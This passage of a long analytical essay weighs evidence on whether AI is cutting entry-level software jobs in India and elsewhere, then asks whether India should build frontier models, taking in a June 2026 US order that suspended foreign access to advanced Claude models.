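Slightly faster productivity growth could cause headcount to shrink instead of growing slowly. Choice Broking's estimate for the latest quarter suggests that the largest firms' revenue is growing at about 4.5 per cent a year. If their revenue per employee rises by 3.7 per cent a year, they need 0.8 per cent more people each year. If it rises by 6 per cent, they need 1.4 per cent fewer.

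### The cuts at TCS

In July 2025 TCS said it would cut about 2 per cent of its workforce, mostly middle and senior staff. The Decoder's *India's 1.5 million annual IT graduates face an industry that's moving on* puts the cut at 12,000 jobs. Chief executive K. Krithivasan denied that AI had made these people unnecessary. He blamed mismatched skills and the difficulty of finding client projects for some employees.

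His explanation is plausible. An employer that used AI to do its simplest work would first need fewer freshers, whereas TCS mostly dismissed people with long experience. But TCS also had a reason to play down AI's role, since a client who hears that AI has replaced 12,000 people will ask for a discount. AI can also cause a skills mismatch, if clients stop paying for managers of large testing teams and start asking for engineers who can run AI agents.

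TCS's headcount fell by 23,460 over the year, almost twice the announced cut. The firm presumably didn't replace many of the people who left by choice, a less visible kind of job loss that Bengio implied when he asked about hiring.

The Star reported that the recruitment firm TeamLease Digital counted close to 40,000 layoffs across Indian technology companies in the year or so to April 2026, including many middle managers. That is less than 1 per cent of Indian IT workers, though a layoff can still be ruinous for the person who loses the job. 虎嗅网's *年轻人不应幻想借AI实现阶层逆袭？* (2026), a Chinese translation of articles from the Financial Times and the Indian newspaper The Pioneer, describes layoffs at the American software company Oracle, where a union says about 10,000 Indian employees lost their jobs. One of them found new work at a quarter of the old salary.

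### Fewer first jobs

Infosys hired about 85,000 new graduates in the year to March 2022, 50,000 the next year and 11,900 the year after that. It hired 15,000 the following year and planned to hire 20,000 in each of the next two. TCS's graduate hiring fell from about 100,000 to 44,000 in one year and has changed little since.

The 2022 figures are a misleading baseline because that year was unusual. TCS had hired about 40,000 freshers in the year to March 2021, so by 2025 its hiring had only fallen back to the pre-boom level. Hiring at Infosys had fallen much further.

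Graduates' prospects had not improved by late 2026. CNA's *As AI reshapes entry-level jobs, India's IT industry grapples* (2026) reported in October that the biggest firms were hiring far fewer graduates, as AI changed the skills employers wanted. In November Nasscom's president, Rajesh Nambiar, warned that graduates might find it harder to enter the industry as AI took over basic coding and software testing. He thought the difficulty could last until India's software exporters had adapted, according to IT之家's *印度IT行业领袖警告：AI或致应届毕业生更难进入科技行业* (2026), which cites Nikkei Asia. His warning carries more weight than a critic's would, because his job is to promote the industry. Nasscom had already conceded in KPMG's *Reorganise or fall behind* (2026) that the industry's traditional reliance on headcount was "breaking".

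Figures on vacancies conflict. IANS's *Indian IT sector's recruitment grows 10 pc annually* (2026) reported in August that demand for technology workers had risen 10 per cent in a year, while demand for entry-level IT staff had eased. The articles that 虎嗅网 translated put active technology vacancies in June at a 28-month low, down 17 per cent from the previous year. The two counts probably cover different employers, but both sources describe weaker entry-level recruitment.

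In 2025, 11.2 per cent of Indian graduates were unemployed, compared with 3.1 per cent of the whole labour force, according to *AI and the vanishing first job* (Pokharna, 2026). These figures are limited evidence about engineers, because the graduate rate covers every subject and IT employs only about 1 per cent of Indian workers. Pokharna also writes that the market for young workers was fragile before AI arrived.

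Competition for the remaining jobs is still severe. The Decoder reports that 42.6 per cent of the about 1.5 million IT graduates a year are ready for a job, or some 640,000 people. Infosys's planned intake would take one in 32 of them.

### Over-hiring, weak demand and the global capability centres

During the pandemic, clients rushed to move their business online, and the services firms hired too many people. If over-hiring is the whole explanation, headcount should have fallen soon after the boom, regardless of what AI could do, and recruitment should have recovered once the surplus was gone.

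The timing of the fall fits this explanation, because in the year to March 2024 AI could suggest code but could rarely finish a substantial task by itself. There is less evidence of a recovery, since the largest firms were still adding almost no staff two years after the correction. The Week's *From IT to construction* (2026) attributes the cuts in entry-level IT jobs to both over-hiring and automation, during a global slowdown.

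Weak client spending slowed both revenue and hiring at the four firms. Their combined revenue grew by 9 per cent in the year to March 2023 and by less than 3 per cent in each of the next two years. But weak spending doesn't explain why the firms earned more with fewer people, unless most of those who left had been idle.

Weak demand is also hard to separate from AI. Noshir Kaka of McKinsey told Ethiraj that companies were funding about 70 per cent of the growth in their data and AI budgets with money from other areas, which leaves less for existing IT contracts. An engineer can therefore lose a project because the client wants to spend the money on AI, even if no model can do the engineer's work. The effect on the engineer is the same as being replaced by a model, although this isn't substitution in Bengio's sense.

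The third possibility is that work has moved from services firms to global capability centres. If so, jobs lost at TCS should reappear at the Indian offices of foreign banks and manufacturers. These centres now employ about 2.36 million people, up from Nasscom's count of about 1.9 million in the year to March 2024. If the two counts are comparable, the centres have added more than eight times as many jobs as the four large firms lost between 2023 and 2025. Not all of those jobs moved from services firms, but the growth shows that foreign companies still want many Indian engineers.

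The shift of jobs to capability centres could also hurt graduates even if AI plays no part. The centres tend to recruit people with experience, often those whom TCS or Infosys has already trained, so the number of first jobs can fall even as the total number of engineers rises.

AI should reduce entry-level work more than experienced work, and have more effect in 2026 than in 2024. Both the weakness in entry-level jobs and the near halt in growth at the large firms after March 2025, when AI agents were becoming useful, fit this pattern. But the move to capability centres would also mean fewer first jobs. India doesn't collect detailed enough data on the tasks engineers do in each kind of company to separate the two effects. ICPP's *India's jobs in transition* recommends an Indian version of O*NET, the American database of the tasks and skills in each occupation.

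*AI and Jobs: This Time Is No Different*, a more optimistic study from ICRIER, adds that fear of AI may itself reduce hiring, because gloomy forecasts make employers cautious. A manager who expects agents to do a fresher's work next year may leave a job unfilled, even if the forecast turns out to be wrong.

Over-hiring probably accounts for most of the fall up to 2024, and the capability centres probably account for much of the gap between the industry's growth and that of its largest firms. AI is a likely reason why the large firms have not resumed mass recruitment since then, but nobody has measured its share. A recovery in client spending would be a good test of AI's effect. If revenue grew by 8 or 9 per cent again and the firms still hired few freshers, neither weak demand nor the old surplus could be the reason. The ratings agency Crisil expects revenue growth and net hiring to stay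 muted this financial year and next (Sangeetha, 2026, *Mass Hiring in the IT Sector a Thing of Past*), so the test may have to wait until 2028.

### The IIT Madras white paper

In a paper released in late October, Ravindran and colleagues treat a job as a set of tasks, of which AI usually takes over only some. If the remaining tasks are too few or too irregular to keep a person busy, the employer gives them to somebody else and the job disappears.

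They divide jobs into two groups. In one, AI does most of the routine work and a person checks it. In the other, a person remains in charge and uses AI as a tool. They put senior software engineering in the second group because it involves designing systems and tracing complicated failures, which AI does not yet do reliably. They say coding tools have reduced the number of entry-level jobs that consist largely of routine programming. The same tool can therefore help a senior engineer and replace the entry-level programmer the firm would once have hired to assist her.

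The paper can't show how common this is because its cases are not a representative sample. They come from the contributors' experience, conversations with practitioners and published sources. Ravindran and colleagues call their classification a hypothesis for later research, and label the growth in demand for senior engineers an industry estimate, not a measurement. They found little rigorous research on which skills AI is automating in India, and no systematic data on what happens to wages or stress in the jobs that remain.

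In the paper's table, an Indian call-centre worker costs 8 to 20 rupees per minute and a good voice AI system costs 4 to 9, so the worker costs about twice as much. These figures don't support the paper's claim of four to five times. The gap could narrow, because according to the paper, AI companies may be charging less than their costs.

The IT services firm Cognizant and the education company Pearson surveyed 750 human-resources leaders about AI. They said AI already performs 37 per cent of entry-level tasks in India, compared with 33 per cent worldwide. These estimates may be inaccurate, since the developers in METR's trial badly misjudged their own speed. People Matters reports that the tasks include documentation, gathering information and routine analysis, so the figure isn't a measure of programming.

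### NITI Aayog's two futures

NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, published *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* with Nasscom and the consultancy BCG a year before the IIT Madras paper. The *Roadmap* estimates that technology services employed 7.5 to 8 million people in 2023, using a broader count than the one behind the usual figure of 6 million. It projects that employment will fall to 6 million by 2031 if India carries on as before, but could reach 10 million if government, universities and companies act together on AI skills.

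From 7.75 million, the first path is a fall of about 3.1 per cent a year and the second a rise of about 3.2 per cent. Nasscom's figure of 2.3 per cent growth in the year to March 2026 is much closer to the second. But one year of growth doesn't rule out the first path, because job losses could come mostly in the later years, as Bengio's argument would imply.

The "up to 4 million" new opportunities promised in the roadmap appear to include jobs that India would merely avoid losing, because the figure is the difference between the good and bad scenarios. Reaching 10 million jobs would add only 2 to 2.5 million to the 2023 total.

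NITI Aayog's productivity estimate comes from BCG's observations of more than 35 pilot projects. AI saved 15 to 25 per cent in coding, testing and documentation but at most 10 per cent in establishing requirements and deploying software. The overall gain was 10 to 20 per cent, enough for a firm to do the same work with 9 to 17 per cent fewer people. Gains reached 50 to 60 per cent for simple applications. These figures date from before October 2025, and the models have improved greatly since, so a similar study today would probably find larger gains.

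### How later senior engineers would learn

A new graduate who tests payment software also learns how it breaks. After some years she can tell a harmless error from a dangerous one, and clients pay well for that judgement. If an AI agent does the testing, the firm saves money now but has nobody learning the system.

AI also makes training more expensive, even if the lessons stay the same. Suppose a fresher costs $10,000 a year and does routine work worth $9,000 a year. Two years of training then cost the firm a net $2,000. If an agent can do the same work for $4,000 a year, the fresher's work is worth only $4,000 a year, and the net cost of training rises to $12,000. If half the recruits leave after two years, the firm's cost for each trained engineer it keeps rises from $4,000 to $24,000.

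Each firm would therefore prefer a competitor to do the training. Capability centres already benefit from other firms' training when they recruit experienced engineers from the services firms. If the services firms train fewer people, the centres will eventually have to train their own or pay more for the experienced engineers who remain.

SightsIn Plus' *Shrinking IT entry-level jobs in India* summarises a test proposed by the economists Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo for whether training freshers is still worthwhile. Under this test, a firm gains little by turning a fresher into an expert unless an expert who uses AI adds a great deal to what AI can do alone. If the expert does, training remains worthwhile even after the fresher's routine work has lost its value.

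Ravindran and colleagues suggest starting juniors on the work of supervising AI. In their example from call centres, a new employee handles the calls that AI can't resolve, then evaluates its performance, and later designs its conversations. A software firm could similarly have freshers look for faults in code written by a model. Infosys already gives new recruits up to 23 weeks of training. But freshers lack the experience needed to spot subtle faults. Ravindran and colleagues consider it an open question whether firms will pay for such career paths or simply hire fewer juniors.

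World Economic Forum (2026) warns that organisations without junior staff will have trouble passing on knowledge and replacing their leaders, and experts CNA interviewed expect a shortage of experienced workers. Infosys's intake in the year to March 2024 was about a seventh of its intake two years earlier, so in the mid-2030s it could have few engineers with ten years' experience in the firm.

That shortage might not matter if Bengio is right about the models. A fresher hired in 2026 would become a senior engineer at about the time Bengio expects AI to have transformed the work, so a firm that agrees with him has less reason to train anyone. If the firm is wrong, it can't quickly reverse the decision. The Swedish payments company Klarna, which Ravindran and colleagues discuss, started recruiting customer-service staff again about 15 months after announcing that AI was doing the work of 700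 agents, but new engineers can't gain ten years' experience in that time.

### How the record fits Bengio and Nilekani

Entry-level hiring has been weak, as Bengio's argument implies it would be in the early years. But over-hiring and the growth of capability centres would also account for much of this weakness. The rest of the record neither confirms nor refutes his argument. He expects the main effect on employment in the 2030s, so the fact that the industry was still adding workers in 2026 does not contradict him.

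When Nilekani dismissed these fears as "hogwash", he was judging the present as well as the future, and his judgement of the present is easier to check. Total employment in Indian IT has grown, which supports him, but the job losses at TCS and Nambiar's warning about graduates show that the fears have some basis. In August, Nilekani himself said that large companies would probably lose jobs while small ones created them, which describes TCS better than his October speech does.

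Balaraman Ravindran, who leads the IIT Madras centre behind the white paper, made the closest forecast in an interview with Warrier (2025), *TCS Hiring 2 Bus Loads Of Kids Every Year Won't Happen*. He predicted that programming jobs would survive but mass campus recruitment would end, and that smaller firms would take some of the work. He worried most about people in their forties who would have to retrain. Much of the fall in recruitment had already happened by that December, so he was only partly predicting it.

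## What has happened to software jobs outside India

Researchers in the United States can follow millions of workers month by month, by age and occupation, which nobody can yet do in India. They have found that companies are hiring fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI, including software development, but have not established that AI is the reason.

### The Stanford payroll study

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed records from ADP, which runs the payroll for firms with more than 26 million American workers. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in the sample each month. Bengio appears to have cited an earlier version of this study on the podcast.

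They rank occupations with ratings that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. GPT-4 went through the tasks that make up each occupation and judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering the quality. Roughly speaking, the score is:

exposure = (tasks a model alone could speed up + ½ × tasks that also need other software) ÷ all tasks

An occupation with ten tasks, four in each of these categories, scores 0.6. Software developers are in the most exposed fifth of occupations, and plumbers are in the least exposed. A high score doesn't mean that AI can replace the worker, since halving the time a task takes could equally help the worker do the job.

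Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). About half of that gap comes from growth in the other occupations, not from job losses in the exposed ones. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the exposed occupations grew by about 10 per cent.

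Earlier versions of the study gave 13 per cent and then 16 per cent, but those figures came from a different method, which compares workers within the same firm:

log(expected employment) = a(firm, exposure group) + b(firm, month) + c(exposure group, month)

Here *a* accounts for the firm's usual mix of jobs, *b* accounts for anything that affects the whole firm in a given month, and *c* is the estimate. Suppose a retailer employs 100 young programmers and 100 young warehouse workers. If it cuts both groups to 90 because of poor sales, *c* doesn't change. If it cuts only the programmers, to 87, the estimate is a relative decline of 13 per cent.

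Treating 13, 16 and 19 per cent as a single series therefore exaggerates the trend. On the simpler measure, the gap was 15 per cent in July 2025 and grew by four points over the next 11 months. The within-firm estimates still point to a decline among young workers, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the precision of these estimates depends on which firms are included. Changes in data processing also affected them more than the simpler estimates. These limitations matter because the within-firm method best addresses the objection that exposed workers happen to work for struggling companies.

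### People whom companies never hired

In the payroll data, the fall in young workers' employment in exposed jobs comes from reduced hiring. Since 2022, hiring has fallen more in these jobs than in others, while young workers in both have become less likely to leave. Bengio's question in New Delhi was likewise about why an employer would hire someone.

In November, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US reached a similar conclusion about American white-collar work. They estimate that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had followed its 2005 to 2019 trend. They say the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place" (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, so the other 800,000 or so are jobs that companies never created.

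This estimate depends heavily on the assumed trend. The shortfall would be about 30 per cent smaller if white-collar employment would have grown 0.2 percentage points a year more slowly than assumed after 2019 for reasons unrelated to AI. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. Their figures on job advertisements are more specific to AI. In industries that use it widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 per cent below its average since 2021, while in the broader economy it hardly changed.

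Governments and central banks in other countries have also found that the change is mostly in hiring. Bank of Canada research shows that unemployed Canadians have found it harder to get work in occupations highly exposed to AI, although workers in those occupations leave or lose their jobs about as often as others. An Irish government report, covered by Gizmodo, found that most AI-related adjustment has been in hiring and entry. California may be an exception, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research there with suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates.

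A fall in hiring takes a long time to show up in total employment. A profession that recruits 100 people a year at age 22, each of whom stays for 40 years, has 4,000 members, 400 of them aged 22 to 25. If it recruits only 80 a year for four years, the youngest group shrinks by 20 per cent and the whole profession by 2 per cent. The lack of any visible effect on total employment, which sceptics often cite, is therefore to be expected at this stage whether or not AI has cut recruitment by a fifth.

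### Other explanations for the gap

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and companies hire less when borrowing is expensive. Other critics blame remote work, which makes it harder to train beginners, or worse schooling during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed fifth, adjusting for each explanation in turn. The ranges below are calculated from their standard errors.

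| Adjusting for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22 to 25 | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15.2 points | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 points | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 points | −19 to +3 |

The interest-rate result isn't quite decisive, because its measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods. It may miss how the 2022 increases affected software companies. The gap kept widening after rates had stabilised and begun to fall, which is better evidence against the interest-rate explanation.

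Education is a much bigger problem for the study. Adjusting for it halves the gap, and the remainder could be due to chance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so the adjustment may remove part of AI's own effect. They also find that among occupations with few graduates, employment fell in those most exposed to AI and grew in those least exposed. Both points are reasonable, but graduates make up no more than 35 per cent of any occupation in the least exposed fifth, which makes it very hard to separate the effect of AI from that of other changes affecting graduates since 2022.

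Frank and colleagues argued in another paper that exposed jobs were already deteriorating before ChatGPT. The payroll data partly support this. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to others up to mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the pandemic boom, mostly before ChatGPT. But a return to normal should have ended in late 2022, and exposed occupations have fallen about 17 points further behind since then.

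The objection that matters most for engineers is that technology companies had over-hired. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' estimate hardly changes when they leave out all computer occupations, and it becomes only slightly smaller when they leave out technology firms. So over-hiring in technology can't explain the general pattern. But because this test excludes software developers, over-hiring could still account for much of the fall in their recruitment, as it probably does in India.

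The size of the gap is also uncertain. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 in the American Community Survey, a large national survey. The smaller figure could be due to chance. The two sources differ mainly in education, health and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, where many developers work, their figures are similar, at 23.1 and 21.3 points.

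ADP's clients are larger than the average firm, and very few in the sample have under ten employees. Ng and Nilekani both expect smaller employers to create many of the new jobs. If smaller employers are already creating them, most of those jobs would be missing from this study's data.

### Replacing and assisting

Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish substitution from augmentation using Anthropic's index, which classifies what people ask Claude to do. The index counts requests to complete a task outright as automation and requests for help learning or checking something as augmentation. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 points lower for each standard deviation by which an occupation's use of Claude leaned towards automation. The effect shrank with age and almost disappeared for workers over 40, who did slightly better in occupations where people used Claude more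 for augmentation.

This is the study's best evidence that AI caused some of the decline, because neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce the same pattern. The evidence is still indirect, because the index records how people use Claude in an occupation, and the person handing over a task could be a student or a freelancer rather than an employer who has decided against hiring a graduate.

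In the American states that use Claude most, employment of young people in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 19 per cent, and the fall was smallest in the states that use it least. This pattern is consistent with AI reducing employment, but states with many technology companies probably both use more AI and had more over-hiring, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

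Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't would help, but ADP makes its clients anonymous, so the Stanford economists can't tell which ones use AI. Even if they could, the comparison might miss jobs that AI had replaced, because growing firms might adopt AI sooner and their strong hiring would hide the losses.

### France and Canada

Employment of young workers appears to be slowing in France too, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) by DG Trésor, part of the French finance ministry. The ministry argues that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect, because too little time has passed and firms' adoption remains modest. It says the first redundancies attributable to AI are mainly in finance and IT, but warns that some employers cite AI to hide their real reasons for cutting jobs. Genre and Parpais surveyed some 7,000 firms for the Banque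 de France, the country's central bank, in early 2026 and found that two thirds of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI. The firms expected it to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

The Canadian findings are harder to reconcile with the Stanford ones. In November, MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reported that Statistics Canada had found that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, and had concluded that AI was not clearly responsible. An earlier study for the agency, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), could not separate AI's influence from the aftermath of the pandemic, rapid population change and trade tensions with the United States.

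Much of the difference may come from the comparison jobs. In the American data, young people's employment in less exposed jobs grew by 10 per cent. Canada has had a general slump in youth employment. Royer and Tapp (2026), in *The Weakest Link*, found it concentrated among teenagers, whose unemployment rate passed 20 per cent by mid-2026, but few teenagers write software for a living.

Suppose that AI cuts hiring of young people in exposed jobs by 10 points, and that a slump cuts it by another 5 points in those jobs but by 15 in shop and restaurant work. Hiring then falls by 15 points in both groups, and a researcher who compares them finds no effect of AI. The American study's 19 per cent gap, by contrast, exaggerates AI's effect if less exposed jobs there grew for reasons unrelated to AI.

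### Software developers

The original Stanford study reported that by July 2025, employment of American developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20 per cent from its peak in late 2022. The August 2026 version still finds a substantial decline in young people's employment in software development.

Developers' employment weakened before capable AI agents existed. According to ADP Research, the United States employed fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years earlier. AI was not capable enough then to have been the main reason.

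Canada shows the same division by age. Redim, summarising Mehdi and Frenette, reports that employment in coding-intensive professions grew between November 2022 and December 2025, but that most of the gains went to people aged 30 to 49, while employment of those under 30 stagnated. Hiring for these jobs fell sharply, according to Signal49's *AI on the Horizon*, but employment can still grow if enough people stay in the jobs they have.

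Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, reported in September that new graduates with degrees in computer science and related fields faced a job market as tough as in a major recession. Ng points out that American job postings for engineers have risen, but this doesn't contradict Palmer's report, because the postings may ask for experience. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also distrust postings as a measure, because AI makes it easy for employers to advertise jobs they have little intention of filling.

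Pay has not behaved as it usually does when demand collapses. For a time after ChatGPT's release, young developers' basic pay grew somewhat faster than older developers', though the difference has since narrowed. One possible reason is that firms stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners. If three developers earn $70,000, $90,000 and $110,000, their average pay is $90,000. Without the lowest-paid developer, the average rises to $100,000 even though nobody has had a raise.

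Some of the missing American jobs may also have moved to India rather than been lost to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap in occupations that people can't do remotely, so offshoring can't explain all of it. But software is easy to write from another country, and India's global capability centres, where foreign companies such as banks employ developers, were expanding quickly in the same years.

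### Present hiring and future models

The hiring data are consistent with AI having begun to replace some of the work companies used to give beginners, and with Bengio's account that this would happen through employers leaving vacancies unfilled. But a mixture of over-hiring, offshoring and problems in the graduate labour market could also explain the data, and that explanation is most plausible for developers.

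Brynjolfsson and colleagues make no forecast. If the gap kept growing at the past year's pace, it would reach about 39 per cent by January 2031, when Bengio's five years end, but there is no good reason to expect that pace to hold. Employers may cut recruitment faster once models pass the break-even success rate for more kinds of work, or cheaper software may increase hiring for some years first.

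Experienced developers have kept their jobs while AI has been weak at judging designs and working out what clients want. Bengio's warning is about models that can do those things too. The developers' record so far is therefore an equally poor guide, because payroll records from before June 2026 can't show what employers would do with such models.

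## Whether India needs frontier models of its own

Bengio also advised India to help build frontier models rather than settle for small ones. Doing so would give India more secure access to AI, and a clash between Washington and Anthropic in June 2026 showed why that matters. But it would do little to keep engineers employed, because an Indian model that can do an engineer's job would replace the engineer just as an American one would.

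### The advice

According to summaries of his New Delhi remarks, Bengio said that a country with only small models would be "out-competed", and that this would be a catastrophe for India. He didn't expect India to pay for frontier models alone and wanted it to pool talent and money with partner countries.

He had explained his reasons more fully at Davos in January, telling Business Today that intelligence brings power, so the countries that control advanced AI will shape the future. He made his comparison with oil while discussing the free AI models on offer in India. He agreed that access was important, but warned India against locking itself in to one vendor or one country and losing the ability to switch.

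Bengio's advice addresses two dangers. The first is that an Indian company that uses weak models may lose customers to a rival with strong ones, which it can avoid by paying for Claude. The second is that the supplier may raise its price or withdraw the service, and paying for Claude does not prevent that.

### The case for small models

The government's economists make the opposing case in the Economic Survey 2025-26's *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*. They argue that catching up with the frontier would be prohibitively expensive and that the rich countries' approach looks increasingly unsustainable. They cite a Financial Times article that put the money OpenAI must raise by 2030 at $207 billion or more, though the Survey misprints the figure as $270 billion. The IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme, has a budget of ₹10,372 crore, or a little over $1 billion.

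Money alone might not be enough, because the United States restricts exports of the most advanced chips. The economists simulated ten years of data-centre growth in India. In their baseline, operators first struggled to borrow and then spent most of the decade waiting for chips. When the economists made finance easier to get and let demand grow faster, operators started waiting for chips sooner. This result follows partly from the assumption that operators had only a chance of getting chips, and only after a delay. The economists call the simulation a stress test, not a forecast.

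They also worry about electricity and water. A large AI data centre can use up to two million litres of water a day, and India's groundwater is already under strain. A small model can run on a phone or an ordinary computer, so a hospital or ministry can keep its data on the premises. Many local needs are modest enough for a small model. The economists' examples of useful AI in India include breast-cancer screening with thermal images, landslide warnings in the Himalayas, and a network that gives 1.8 million farmers better access to markets.

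Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, said at the summit that small models could handle 95 per cent of the world's AI workloads, according to *India’s AI ‘Third Track’* (2026). Even if he is right, a count of workloads may treat translating a sentence and a month of programming as equal.

Under the earlier cost formula, small models make sense when they succeed nearly as often as frontier models. In that example, each attempt at an eight-hour engineering task cost $10 for the model and $40 for an engineer to check the result. Suppose a small model costs only $1 but succeeds 30 per cent of the time, while the frontier model succeeds 50 per cent of the time. Each accepted task then costs about $137 with the small model and $100 with the frontier model. If both succeed 95 per cent of the time, the small model is cheaper, at $43 against $53. The economists are therefore probably right that small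 models are enough for crop prices, though Bengio is probably right that software engineering needs frontier models.

The two sides are also closer than Bengio's criticism suggests. The economists call passive consumption "the riskiest position of all" and warn that foreign companies may no longer need Indian IT firms. They admit that India will learn useful things from the frontier projects it has already begun. In a footnote, they recommend one of Bengio's talks on safety. They disagree with him mainly about where India should spend most of its money.

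### Who earns the income

Suppose a client used to pay an Indian services firm $240 for the eight-hour task. A frontier model that succeeds half the time now does the task, and two attempts cost $20. The firm bills $96 for the 3.2 hours its Indian engineers spend checking both attempts. India's income from the task falls from $240 to $96 if the model is American and to $116 if it is Indian.

Owning the model thus recovers only $20 of the $144 that India loses, and some of that $20 pays for imported chips. To make up the whole loss, the model's owner would have to sell about seven such tasks for every one that Indian engineers used to do. This is possible for a company with customers worldwide, but the money would go mainly to its shareholders and a small, highly skilled staff. A fresher who wanted a job testing software would still not have one. The government could tax the company's profits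 to fund retraining, but it can't easily tax those of a company in California.

Secure access would protect some jobs more directly. Services firms need a model to deploy AI for their clients, and many of their engineers now work with one. TCS, for instance, is providing Claude to 50,000 of its employees. In June 2026 it briefly looked possible that Indian engineers would lose a good model while their American competitors kept it, which would have given clients a reason to move the work.

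### The American order of June 2026

On Friday 12 June, days after the release of Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using that model and the more powerful Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order applied inside and outside the United States and covered the company's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone but kept its other models running.

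The government cited national security but gave no details in its letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It said the method had uncovered only minor software flaws, which other companies' models could also find.

The restrictions lasted 18 days. Washington lifted them late on 30 June, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. But Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Fable 5 became widely available again, but according to Newsday, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to selected US-based organisations that the government had approved, which left Indian companies without it.

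The order did little immediate damage in India. *Tech experts pitch for Sovereign AI as US blocks access* (2026) reported no direct impact in the first day, and Indian firms could fall back on slightly older versions of Claude. But the order was alarming because it singled out people by nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, told companies to consider whether they needed to check the nationality of their AI users. With such checks, a New York bank's American staff could have kept using Fable 5 while its contractors in Bengaluru lost it.

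It was also a surprise. Only four months earlier, at the New Delhi summit, American officials had promoted their country's chips, cloud services and models as a way for partners to build "sovereign" AI, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026).

India is Anthropic's second-largest market, and the order changed the debate there within days. *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) described calls to use open-source and Chinese models and proposals for a fund of ₹500 billion (about $5 billion) a year. Each year, the fund would spend nearly five times the IndiaAI Mission's entire budget. *National Security vs AI Access* (Kapoor, 2026) reported that President Macron said France and India were exploring closer cooperation on AI, roughly as Bengio had recommended. Others drew the opposite lesson and argued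 that India should prioritize small language models, which would also free it from foreign suppliers (Shaastra, *Why AI is thinking small*, 2026).

The order showed that relying on one American company is risky, but not which alternative India should choose. Even the proposed fund would spend only $25 billion over five years, about an eighth of what OpenAI reportedly needs by 2030. Ten countries that each contributed as much would have $250 billion. OpenAI spends much of its money on serving customers, so a coalition could probably train a competitive model for less, but the comparison shows why Bengio insists on partners. They would have to agree on where to put the data centres and who may use the model. India would also need a guarantee that none of them could later cut it off as Washington had.

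### Building on open-weight models

India could instead use a strong *open-weight model* that someone else has trained, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A downloaded model keeps working even if a foreign government objects, so the comparison with oil does not hold here, since a country has to buy more oil after burning what it has.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how much quality India would give up by using open-weight models. For each one, Raschka looked for the date when a publicly available closed model first matched its score on an index of many tests. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind closed models.

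These figures change quickly. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag has grown by one day each day since. The laboratories may also have had stronger private models for some time. But Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a similar lag of about four months, using METR's data on the length of tasks.

A lag of three or four months hardly matters to a bank that will take years to reorganise its work, but it could matter to a services firm competing for a contract. Fable 5.2 completed more than twice as many projects on the Remote Labor Index as Fable 5, which came out five months earlier. Ergo scores about the same as Fable 5 on Raschka's index, so a firm restricted to Ergo might do far worse than a rival with the newest Claude. Kimi is closer to the frontier, and Willison reports that Moonshot charges half as much for it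 as Anthropic charges for Claude Opus 5.5.

Open weights don't make India independent, though. It still needs chips to run the models, and Moonshot or Amazon could keep its next model private. Washington debated banning open weights this summer but decided against it. Mozilla also found that none of 16 notable open releases came with the full recipe for its training data, so Indian engineers can adapt such a model but can't rebuild it. The Survey considers practical knowledge of how to train large models important, because much of it exists only in the heads of people who have done it.

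For most Indian companies, open-weight models are nevertheless the best insurance available now, and they cost a tiny fraction of what a frontier programme would. They won't protect engineers' jobs either, because Infosys's clients can also download open-weight models such as Kimi.

### What the IndiaAI Mission has produced

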